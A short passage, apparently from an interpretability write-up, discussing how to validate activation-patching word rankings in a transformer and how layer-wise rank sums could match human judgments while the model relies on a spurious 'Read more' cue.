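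If the check on the cue used the same replacement words as patching at layer 0, the layer 0 ranking would pass almost automatically, because the check and the patching would measure the same thing. The test would be more useful for later layers and merged rankings. For example, if the first transformer layer moved the information in "Read more" to another position, a rank sum over seven layers might put "dull" and "lifeless" first. That ranking would match people's judgments even though the model relied on "Read more".
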